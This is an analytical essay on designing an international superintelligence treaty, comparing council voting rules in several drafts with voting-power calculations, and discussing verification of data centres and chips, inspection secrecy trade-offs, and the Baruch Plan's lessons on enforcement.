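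If each of the 15 members had one vote and a decision needed eight to pass, each member would have 6.7% of the voting power. The United States and China together would have 13%, despite their lead in AI. The ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that the five permanent members were also the five original nuclear-weapon states, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed without them. The comparison works for the United States and China, but Russia, Britain and France matter much less to AI than they did to nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, yet they would have to win elections for seats on the council.

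The draft takes its voting rules from the IAEA, where great powers have worked without a veto for decades. This has posed less risk to them because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. Under a superintelligence treaty, inspectors would mainly visit American and Chinese data centres.

Suppose the five permanent members therefore insisted on a veto. A decision would need all five of them plus three of the ten elected members. There are 968 combinations that meet this test, and each permanent member is decisive in all of them. An elected member is decisive only if it is one of exactly three elected members voting yes, which happens in 36 combinations. The total number of decisive cases is

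5 × 968 + 10 × 36 = 5,200

Each permanent member would have 968 ÷ 5,200, or about 18.6%, of the power, and each elected member about 0.7%. The elected members would be weaker than the Security Council's, who have about 1.7% each, because a Security Council resolution needs nine votes, so at least four must come from elected members.

The draft's use of "majority" is also unclear. Ten members make a quorum. If a majority means more than half of the whole council, eight of those ten would have to agree, but if it means more than half of those present, six would be enough. For changes to training thresholds and other technical rules, the draft counts only members "present and voting", so if ten attended and four abstained, four governments could change the training limits for every party. The commentary on the draft, however, says the same decision needs a majority of council members, which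 would be eight.

The quorum rule also lets any six members block a decision by staying away, because the council cannot meet with only nine. The five permanent members would therefore need just one ally to block a decision by boycott, whereas defeating it with everyone present would take eight votes. Negotiators could fix both problems by requiring eight votes in favour regardless of attendance, which would make a quorum unnecessary for ordinary decisions.

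Governments should get the division of seats and votes right the first time. Under *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, a third of the parties must support an amendment before it can be considered, and every party must accept a change to the voting procedures.

### Two governments, each able to block

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, all "proactive" decisions of the executive council require consensus. Each member can also veto decisions of the technical body that carries out the treaty. With only the United States and China on the council, each has half the power, and a decision passes in only one of the four possible combinations of their votes, when both vote in favor.

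Both governments must agree on the director-general and the budget, so a deadlock between them could leave the technical body without a head or without money. If recalling a director-general counts as a proactive decision, either government could also keep one in office after the other had stopped trusting them.

Challenge inspections also require consensus, and the draft does not exclude the government under suspicion from the vote, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The US–China draft partly makes up for these vetoes because both governments would run their own verification and receive everything the technical body learned.

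Other parties could join the council's discussions only if the council selected them. They could not vote and would not have to pay toward the regular budget. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power over AI development may join the council later, but leave the choice to negotiation. MIRI describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries.

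The draft has no separate procedure for admitting a council member. Admitting one would presumably take an amendment, which both founders would have to approve. Each new member would also have a veto. With five members, only one of the 32 possible combinations of votes would pass a decision, and with ten, only one of 1,024. The founders would therefore have a good reason to admit nobody, even if they had promised other governments a role. They could avoid this problem by keeping the consensus rule for themselves and giving later members ordinary votes.

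### Fifty-two per cent for the United States

Forethought would tie votes to equity, as in a company. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning they have stopped training frontier models on their own. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries would have votes.

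Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and the United States would hold more than half the votes, so it could make them alone. Its Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote can change the outcome, would be 100%, and every other member's would be zero. Britain or Japan would be like a minority shareholder, with a right to profits but no control over most of what the project does.

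Washington would find it harder to control major decisions, including what values the AI should follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For these, Forethought's proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The founders together hold 67% of the equity. If every other shareholder had votes and opposed a decision, the founders would need to be almost unanimous to pass it, since losing an ally with even a 1% stake would leave them short.

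This protection could disappear if companies bought the shares. Suppose they bought the whole 23%, and the project recalculated votes over the 77% that could still vote. The United States would then have

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

of the votes, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. Companies would have to buy only 22 of the 23 points for this to happen. It could also happen on the first day, before anyone had bought the 23%, if unsold shares did not count.

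The founders' agreement would then be the only check on the United States, but a substantial one, because it would need the support of five of its eight allies. By the Banzhaf measure, the United States would have about 25% of the voting power and each ally about 9.4%, with New Zealand having as much as Japan.

However, the draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. With the recalculated votes, the United States could decide alone which values the AI follows, which countries are in good standing and how to amend the treaty. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought wants no single country to control superintelligence. But governments would sign the treaty text, so their lawyers would need to restore the missing requirement.

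Forethought also proposes physical checks. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and decrypting a model would take two-thirds of the founders, if engineers can make that work. All founders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, so an ally would have some power even if it lost every vote, as long as its switch worked.

The original Intelsat shows that allies can win better terms later. Under the interim agreement, the American member began with about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement capped each member's share at 40%.

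### Why governments bargain harder over rules that last

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon treats cooperation between states as two linked problems. Governments must first agree on one of many possible deals, and then make sure everyone keeps it. Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats today loses years of cooperation. Fearon pointed out that a better deal also benefits a state for years, so the same expectation gives states a reason to hold out for one.

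To see both effects, suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to each government. Cheating brings a one-time gain of 50 but ends the agreement, and a better share of the votes would add 2 a year.

| Expected life of the agreement | Loss from cheating | Value of better voting terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | 6 | Cheating pays; a year's delay to get better terms does not |
| 20 years | 200 | 40 | Cheating does not pay; a delay of almost 4 years could |

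Holding out helps a government only if the other side gives in. If both hold out, they can both lose years of benefits.

Fearon found this pattern in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. By that standard, Guterres's request for an AI framework within a year is a weak deadline, because nothing happens to a government that misses it.

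Fearon also applied the argument to the Cold War. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave Washington bargaining power it should not "cheaply" give up. Fearon sees the early arms race as partly a standoff over terms, in which American leaders accepted the cost because they expected the Soviet Union to give way first.

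Fearon acknowledges a gap in the evidence. If governments think nobody could enforce a deal, they may never negotiate seriously, so historians can mostly study only talks in which enforcement looked possible. Those talks will seem to be about terms. For example, once satellites made it possible in the early 1960s to count missiles without sending inspectors, the United States and the Soviet Union could bargain seriously, and they argued mainly about which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

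Several cases fit the theory. States without nuclear weapons accepted the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty after negotiating its initial duration down from unlimited to 25 years. Intelsat's founders agreed on interim terms quickly, but the conference on permanent terms lasted from 1969 to 1971. WAICO's members agreed within a year to a voting rule that leaves China without a veto, perhaps because WAICO has little power over any of them.

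A superintelligence treaty would be at the difficult end of this range. The US–China council draft has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. The theory therefore predicts long fights over who sits on the council.

The risk of waiting could change that prediction. A government that expects a rival to build a dangerous system within two years has little to gain from a four-year fight over votes, while one that thinks the danger is slight and its own position is improving has less reason to hurry. Dulles's reasoning would appeal to an American official who believes that the US lead in chips will grow. A Chinese official who expects domestic chips to catch up could reason the same way, and talks would stall if both were confident.

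No government has yet begun bargaining over votes in a superintelligence treaty, so Fearon's theory has not been tested directly. If it is right, disputes over seats should intensify once inspections look workable, because governments will then expect the rules to bind them.

Negotiators could lower the stakes of choosing a voting rule by having it expire before the ban does. The first council might serve for five years, after which a different voting rule, already written into the treaty, would take effect automatically. If the treaty didn't name a replacement, the governments that benefited from the first rule could refuse to change it. Forethought also calls its plan's terms interim, but they could last until five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner.

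### Which rule each government could accept

The United States would almost certainly reject the ISIA draft's council. After losing the vote on the UN Panel heavily, it would see 15 equal votes as a way to lose again with greater consequences. Its proposals at the WTO also suggest it would reject the council. According to Naidu, Washington wants members to agree that each country judges for itself when its essential security is at stake, with no review by a trade panel. A government with that view would probably accept little other than a veto of its own or a majority of weighted votes.

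China's position is less predictable. It advocates sovereign equality and accepted majority voting in WAICO, but WAICO cannot restrict a Chinese developer. China has a veto in the Security Council and uses it. It might expect more friends than the United States among ten elected members, which would make the ISIA draft less threatening to China than to the United States. Even so, China would probably want a veto in any body that could close a Chinese data centre, and it would have no reason to accept an American majority of 52%.

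Russia would gain a permanent seat under the ISIA draft and nothing under the US–China one. Its recent declarations suggest that it would also ask for a veto. Britain would do reasonably well under either the ISIA draft or Forethought's plan. France would have a permanent seat under the ISIA draft but is not among Forethought's nine founders, so it would have a much stronger preference than Britain for the ISIA draft.

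The EU has shown some interest in limiting vetoes. It has proposed that WTO members who block a decision should have to explain why, and that one country or a small group should not be able to keep agreements among other members out of the WTO. A double majority might suit the EU, provided its members kept enough votes to protect the AI Act.

India defends consensus at the WTO, which lets it block decisions without permanent status. It has long wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council, and would object to a new body that gave permanent seats to the same five countries. But India has held one of the IAEA's seats for countries advanced in nuclear technology since the agency began. It could therefore find it easier to accept similar seats for countries advanced in AI, if the criteria gave it a realistic chance of qualifying.

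The African Group and the least developed countries also defend consensus at the WTO. For a small state, the ability to object is worth more than one vote in 190. These countries might still accept majority voting if their regions got elected seats with some power. The ISIA draft promises "equitable geographic representation" but doesn't fix the number of seats for each region, so that number would be one of their first questions.

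None of the three drafts has a voting rule that all these governments are likely to accept. The United States and China agree only on rules that let each of them block decisions, so a veto is hard to avoid.

### For and against a great-power veto

The strongest reason to grant a veto is that the treaty cannot work without the countries that would demand one. If a majority ordered the United States to close its largest data centres, nobody could force it to obey, and it could leave with three-quarters of the computing power in the large clusters. A veto keeps the council from making decisions that would break up the treaty. The founders of the UN gave the major powers a veto in 1945 for much the same reason.

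A veto can also protect the ban. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes it harder for governments under short-term pressure to relax the limits. If an American president wanted to raise the training threshold to help a struggling company, China could block the change.

But a veto can block a stricter limit just as effectively, and a fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as algorithms improve. A government that wanted the ban to fail would only have to block every update and wait. A government that had broken the treaty could also use its veto to escape punishment.

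Vetoes also put everyone without one at a disadvantage. The table compares several rules for a 15-seat council with the Security Council and the two-member council. A decision by 15 members needs eight votes, except in the Security Council, where it needs nine.

| Rule | United States and China, each | Russia, Britain and France, each | Each elected member | Vote combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
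| No veto (ISIA draft) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 50% |
| Any two permanent members can block together | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 16% |
| Veto for the United States and China only | 26.5% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 18% |
| Veto for all five permanent members | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0.7% | 3% |
| UN Security Council | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| US–China council | 50% | No seat | No seat | 25% |

Giving the veto to all five permanent members looks like the worst choice for an AI council. Compared with a veto for the United States and China alone, it cuts the share of voting combinations that pass from 18% to 3% and leaves the elected members with about a fifth as much power. In return, it gives blocking power to three countries with a small share of the world's AI computing. Russia might refuse to join without a veto, which would be a real loss, but a permanent seat without one might be enough for Britain and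 France.

A fairer compromise would be to block a decision only when at least two permanent members oppose it. The United States could usually hope for support from Britain or France, and China from Russia. But neither could be sure of its ally's support, and a veto is valuable mainly because it is certain. Both countries would probably accept this rule only for decisions that did not threaten their main interests.

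Limiting what a veto covers may therefore be more useful. The United States and China could each veto new obligations, such as restrictions on another field of research, while an ordinary majority approved inspections and the methods for testing models. The Security Council already exempts procedural matters from the veto. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain in some votes, but permanent members have often ignored that rule, so an AI treaty would have to specify who decides when such a rule applies.

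A veto would also be less dangerous if the training threshold fell automatically unless the council voted to stop it, because a veto would then block attempts to stop the tightening. Washington and Beijing might each demand a slower timetable in exchange for accepting this rule.

A deadlocked council may still look busy. One warning sign would be a director-general who keeps renewing 30-day emergency limits because the council can neither confirm nor reject them. Others would be a long vacancy in that post, or a chair who stops putting contested proposals on the agenda. Members might also start settling important questions in smaller groups, as the 66 countries did with electronic commerce. A trade agreement can work among only the countries that want it, but a limit on superintelligence agreed in a smaller group might leave out the government whose veto had blocked it.

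## Inspecting laboratories and data centres without exposing secrets

A council's vote for an inspection achieves little if guards turn the inspectors away or let them see only locked server racks. How much sovereignty a state gives up to verification depends on who may enter a building, what they may look at and who can refuse. The owner of a large data centre in Texas now decides who enters, subject to American law. Under the US–China council draft, Chinese inspectors could also enter, and American inspectors could enter a data centre in Guizhou.

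### The trade-off between proof and secrecy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why rivals keep arming when an agreement to stop would save both of them money. They thought fear of cheating, the usual explanation, was incomplete because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where the state is weak. An inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

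A simplified version of their argument shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. If *p* is the chance of detection, inspections deter cheating when

10*p* ≥ 30(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 75%

Suppose also that inspections with a detection rate of *p* give the other side secrets worth 20*p* in a conflict, while keeping the agreement is worth 12 to it. It will exploit the secrets once *p* exceeds 60%. Because the detection rate must be at least 75% but cannot safely exceed 60%, no deal is possible. If a better inspection method cut the value of the secrets to 14*p*, any detection rate from 75% to about 86% would work. If inspections leaked nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

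Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security service that concealed weapons work and also protected Saddam Hussein. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

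Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in dockyards where spies could count them. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance with a limit on aircraft, and Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows one way to inspect sites without exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept the same visits to its own factories. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

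The three settings Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Because they chose widely differing settings instead of drawing a sample, their evidence shows that the trade-off is common but not what share of failed negotiations it explains.

### Why AI is a hard case

A very large data centre is hard to hide and takes a long time to build, but an observer outside the fence would struggle to tell what its chips are doing. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model.

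Coe and Vaynman found that inspections are most dangerous when the thing being checked is close to other secrets. In a data centre, the chips that inspectors need to examine hold a model's weights in memory. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas an inspector who sees a missile only learns about it. Training methods are even easier to take, because an inspector can remember them. A military cluster used for codebreaking may have nothing to do with superintelligence, but inspectors can confirm that only by learning something about what it does.

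### The checks in the US–China draft

Scher and colleagues would begin by locating the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites. It would hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. The register would reveal how much computing power a country has and where, including what belongs to its military and intelligence agencies, so the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army would probably both object. China might also object because serial numbers could show which chips had reached it despite American export controls. But governments have shared lists like this before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons.

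Chips missing from the register are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less intrusive way to confirm where known chips are. Trusted servers at fixed places send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner reveals almost nothing else, but the method cannot find undeclared chips.

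Next, the draft would track new chips from the factory until they are installed at a declared site, and halt production at any plant where this was impossible. Few plants would need watching, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The secrets at risk are manufacturing recipes, the share of chips that come out usable, and customers' orders. TSMC and Nvidia would object on commercial grounds, and China would object because it is building its own chip industry partly to escape foreign control. The INF Treaty let inspectors monitor the gates of a former missile plant for up to 13 years. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles there without entering the plant. Counting chips at the gate would protect the recipes in the same way, though chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles.

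Monitoring how people use the chips would be the most intrusive step. The draft's methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If none of these gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Model weights, training code and customers' data would be at risk, so OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek would object, as would a bank or hospital that rented the machines. The draft also suggests a mechanism for the council to disable chips remotely, which the ISIA draft does not mention. Defence ministries would worry that others might learn to use it.

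For sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreigners. That concession may be necessary to get the military's support, but a government that planned to cheat would do it at those sites.

Inspectors would sometimes not need to see the work itself. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster links between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could hinder training by fitting slow cables, then check only that nobody had replaced them. This would become less reliable if developers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft would restrict research into such methods.

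As well as relying on machines, the draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this practical. Companies would object because those staff know their unpublished training methods. The researcher's own government could also supervise the interview. This might prevent abuse, but a Chinese engineer would be very unlikely to report a secret state project with a Chinese official in the room, and an American might hesitate too.

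Whistleblowers could report privately. Parties would have to offer them and their families asylum, and no one could use confidentiality agreements to silence them. The Chinese government would probably see these protections as an invitation to defect, and the US government would feel the same if an engineer took classified knowledge to China.

Finally, each government would use its own intelligence services to check compliance, and the others would promise not to interfere or conceal anything. Earlier arms treaties used similar wording to protect spy satellites. This draft also covers cyber capabilities, so China could argue that an American laboratory was interfering with verification by shutting out Chinese hackers. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, but lawyers could argue for years about what that allows. The White House already accuses Chinese groups of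 stealing American AI, so it would be unlikely to accept the clause as written.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the trade-off if it reported only whether a state had complied. The US–China draft gives up this advantage by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments, because its drafters expect neither government to rely on somebody else's conclusions. The ISIA draft protects secrets better, because the agency would share information about a declared training run only if it found a violation. But both sides would have to trust the agency, and Iraq's experience shows why a government might not.

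### What inspectors could check without seeing the secrets

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that a developer used its declared chips as it claimed, that this use followed the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden clusters. A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so if inspectors catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, the treaty's real detection rate is about 30%.

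One proposal for checking declared work is a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The developer supplies its weights, code and data, and the inspectors supply their tests. The cluster reruns randomly chosen stretches of training to check whether they produce the claimed results. The inspectors control the hardware, and the developer controls what information leaves the cluster, which might be only a "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a related approach with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using hardware designed to keep data confidential during safety tests.

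A developer could still bring a compliant model to the guarded cluster and train another one elsewhere in the building. Inspectors would therefore use power meters and other sensors to estimate the total work done at the site, then compare it with the declared work. These estimates are imprecise, and on a site with 100,000 H100s, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three days.

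The treaty drafts and the verification research differ in scale. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, but two thousand H100s running for two months would do about ten times as much computing as the draft allows in one training run. Even if these methods all worked as intended, they might not be able to enforce a limit this low. Negotiators would need more precise methods or a higher limit, and a higher limit would carry its own risks.

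The methods also differ widely in readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Security features inside the chips could reveal the most about how the chips are used while keeping the data confidential, but hackers have often broken such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

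| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | What equipment is in the building | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know and will tell | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Possible with existing technology |
| Repeating declared work on a guarded cluster | Whether the results match | Researchers still need ways to catch faked records |
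| Power meters and other sensors | Total work done, within a margin of error | Unsolved technical problems |
| Taps on the links between chips | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features in chips | Which code and data the chips used | Perhaps two to five years for robust versions |

To reduce what each side must trust, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of every chip inside. This would provide raw evidence of what the chips had done, but inspectors would still need other tests to decide whether that activity was legal.

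Research bans are harder to verify than limits on computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods and considers loss of privacy among their drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Inspectors would have to monitor many innocent people to find such a group.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles secrets

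The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a compromise called managed access to open chemical plants and military bases to inspectors without exposing everything inside. The inspected state must admit the team, but it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also have inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

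Some of these precautions would carry over to AI. Random selection, for instance, would work well in a building with thousands of identical server racks. But the convention also lets the host log off its computers, which in a data centre would hide what inspectors had come to see.

Inspectors also have less time to find evidence at an AI site than at a chemical plant, because an operator can delete a model in minutes, whereas chemicals can leave traces for weeks. Both MIRI drafts give a government up to 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but the operator could still send a model out over the network. An AI treaty would need to require that, as soon as the council calls an inspection, the operator keep the machines running, preserve the logs and either cut the outside link or record its traffic.

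The Chemical Weapons Convention's three-quarters rule makes challenge inspections hard to block, because 31 of the executive council's 41 members would have to vote against one within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. The ISIA draft instead requires a majority to approve an inspection, so a government that did not want to offend China could help to block an inspection there by abstaining. Under the chemical convention, it would have to vote openly against the inspection.

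The ISIA draft would also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country and require both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, but the draft does not stop a government from rejecting all of them after it learns of an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits such late rejections, and an AI treaty should too.

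However, no challenge inspection has taken place since the convention entered into force in 1997. The United States has publicly accused other parties of violations without requesting one. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence sources, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can show that it has. The convention's voting rule is better on paper than the ISIA draft's, but governments may still be too cautious to request inspections under it.

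When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it weakened the inspection procedure by letting the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception. If Congress did the same for a superintelligence treaty, a president could close the most important data centres to inspectors, and China would probably claim the same right.

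### When the secrets belong to companies

Most of the secrets in an American data centre belong to companies. Companies do not sign treaties, so their government would consent to inspections on their behalf, even though a leak could harm them far more than it harmed the government. Inspectors also need to understand frontier AI, so many would have worked for a competitor or might join one later.

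Companies accept inspectors when the law requires it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present. Foreign inspectors are harder to accept, but the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention after helping to design and rehearse its inspections. AI developers could rehearse inspections on an obsolete model, whose secrets are no longer worth much.

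The US Constitution also limits inspections, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The chemical convention allows for this by letting a state take account of its constitutional duties on searches and property when it grants access. If an American owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. In an AI case, the evidence might come from Chinese intelligence, which Beijing would probably not want to show to an American judge. The US government would have only 24 hours to persuade the judge to issue the warrant.

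The US Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. Congress could try to add AI by licensing large data centres and making inspection a condition of the licence, but the current administration rejects mandatory licensing. If an inspection ordered by the government exposed a developer's best model, the government could also owe the developer a great deal in compensation, because the court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property.

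### Will states accept intrusive inspections?

Supporters of a treaty can reply that states already admit inspectors when they gain enough in return, as many have under the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997, after Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme partly in buildings near those inspectors were visiting. Under the protocol, inspectors can visit places that a state has not declared as nuclear sites, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. Scher and colleagues count 144 states that had accepted these terms by June 2025. The protocol also allows managed access to protect commercial secrets.

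These states accept a good deal of intrusion in return for nuclear trade and some assurance about their neighbours. Others have accepted less, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman would predict. Brazil has long declined to adopt the protocol. In 2004 it put screens around its centrifuges to hide their design, and the IAEA agreed to check the plant without seeing them in full. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of its enrichment plants but, as Coe and Vaynman note, not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors there might have identified targets for a later attack.

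The protocol is weakest as a precedent for the United States and China, where AI inspectors would do most of their work. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, both accepted versions that suited them. The American version excludes activities of direct national security significance, and the Chinese version is much narrower than the model protocol. The 144 acceptances therefore mostly show that states without nuclear weapons will let inspectors confirm that they have none.

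The INF Treaty and START I are better evidence that leading powers will open their own sites. Under START I, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But missiles had no civilian customers, and each side knew fairly well what the other's looked like. Frontier AI is both a commercial product and a possible source of military advantage, so a leak could do more damage, and governments would have to fear superintelligence enough to accept that greater risk.

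That fear could change with a new leader or a serious accident. In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can make arms control between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. If a chance to negotiate came suddenly, negotiators would need inspection methods that already worked. MIRI suggests that the United States and China test methods together before they commit to limits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that checks on exported chips could provide practice even without a treaty.

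If the inspections began to fail, the first signs would probably look like administrative problems. A government might classify more of its data centres as sensitive each year, reject experienced inspectors or take longer to grant access. Inspectors could keep reporting no violations while seeing less and less of the computing that mattered.

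## Deciding who broke the rules and what follows

If inspectors find a hall of undeclared chips, the owner may say that they are spare parts or that a clerk left them off the register. Someone must then decide whether the state has broken the treaty, and someone must act on that decision. Governments first faced both problems with a dangerous new technology in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

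### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on most atomic activity. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they deliberately left punishment out of their report to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. They thought of the authority as a warning system. A country that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and the advisers expected the other members to go to war in that time (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*).

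Bernard Baruch, the presidential adviser Harry Truman chose to negotiate at the UN, thought a warning was not enough. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the authority and added penalties. The treaty would list the offences in advance, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Baruch estimated that a country could use a seized plant to build a bomb within 12 months, which he considered too little time for a long debate.

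The plan would also have made violations easier to recognise. Only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, so inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to ask what it was for. The two MIRI drafts similarly presume that any unauthorised training run above their limits is aimed at superintelligence.

Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable. Punishing a great power could mean war. The United States had supported the veto a year earlier because it did not want anyone to order American forces into action without its consent. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, could therefore defend a rule Washington had helped to write. In July he said it would be wrong, "and perhaps fatal", to undermine unanimity among the permanent members.

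### Controls first or disarmament first

The two governments also disagreed about whether a ban or controls should come first. Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons and adding enforcement measures later. Baruch wanted the controls first, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system was working.

Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs while the Soviet Union could still build some in secret. Under Baruch's, the United States would have kept its bombs, with no date for giving them up, while the Soviet Union admitted foreign managers and inspectors. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll less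 than a month after the talks opened.

Neither side conceded much. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says that Stalin approved a proposal in November for permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system. Time's *Atomic Age* reported in December that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility. Baruch accepted a Canadian amendment that sent the text back for redrafting, but the ban on vetoes survived. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

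The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even if Baruch had not insisted on punishment that no country could veto. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Wu does describe one opening that the Americans may have missed in 1947, when the Soviet Union offered to let the control body take majority decisions "in appropriate cases" and the Americans did not explore which cases those were. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that AI researchers mostly treat the plan as a cautionary tale. One study it reviews concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

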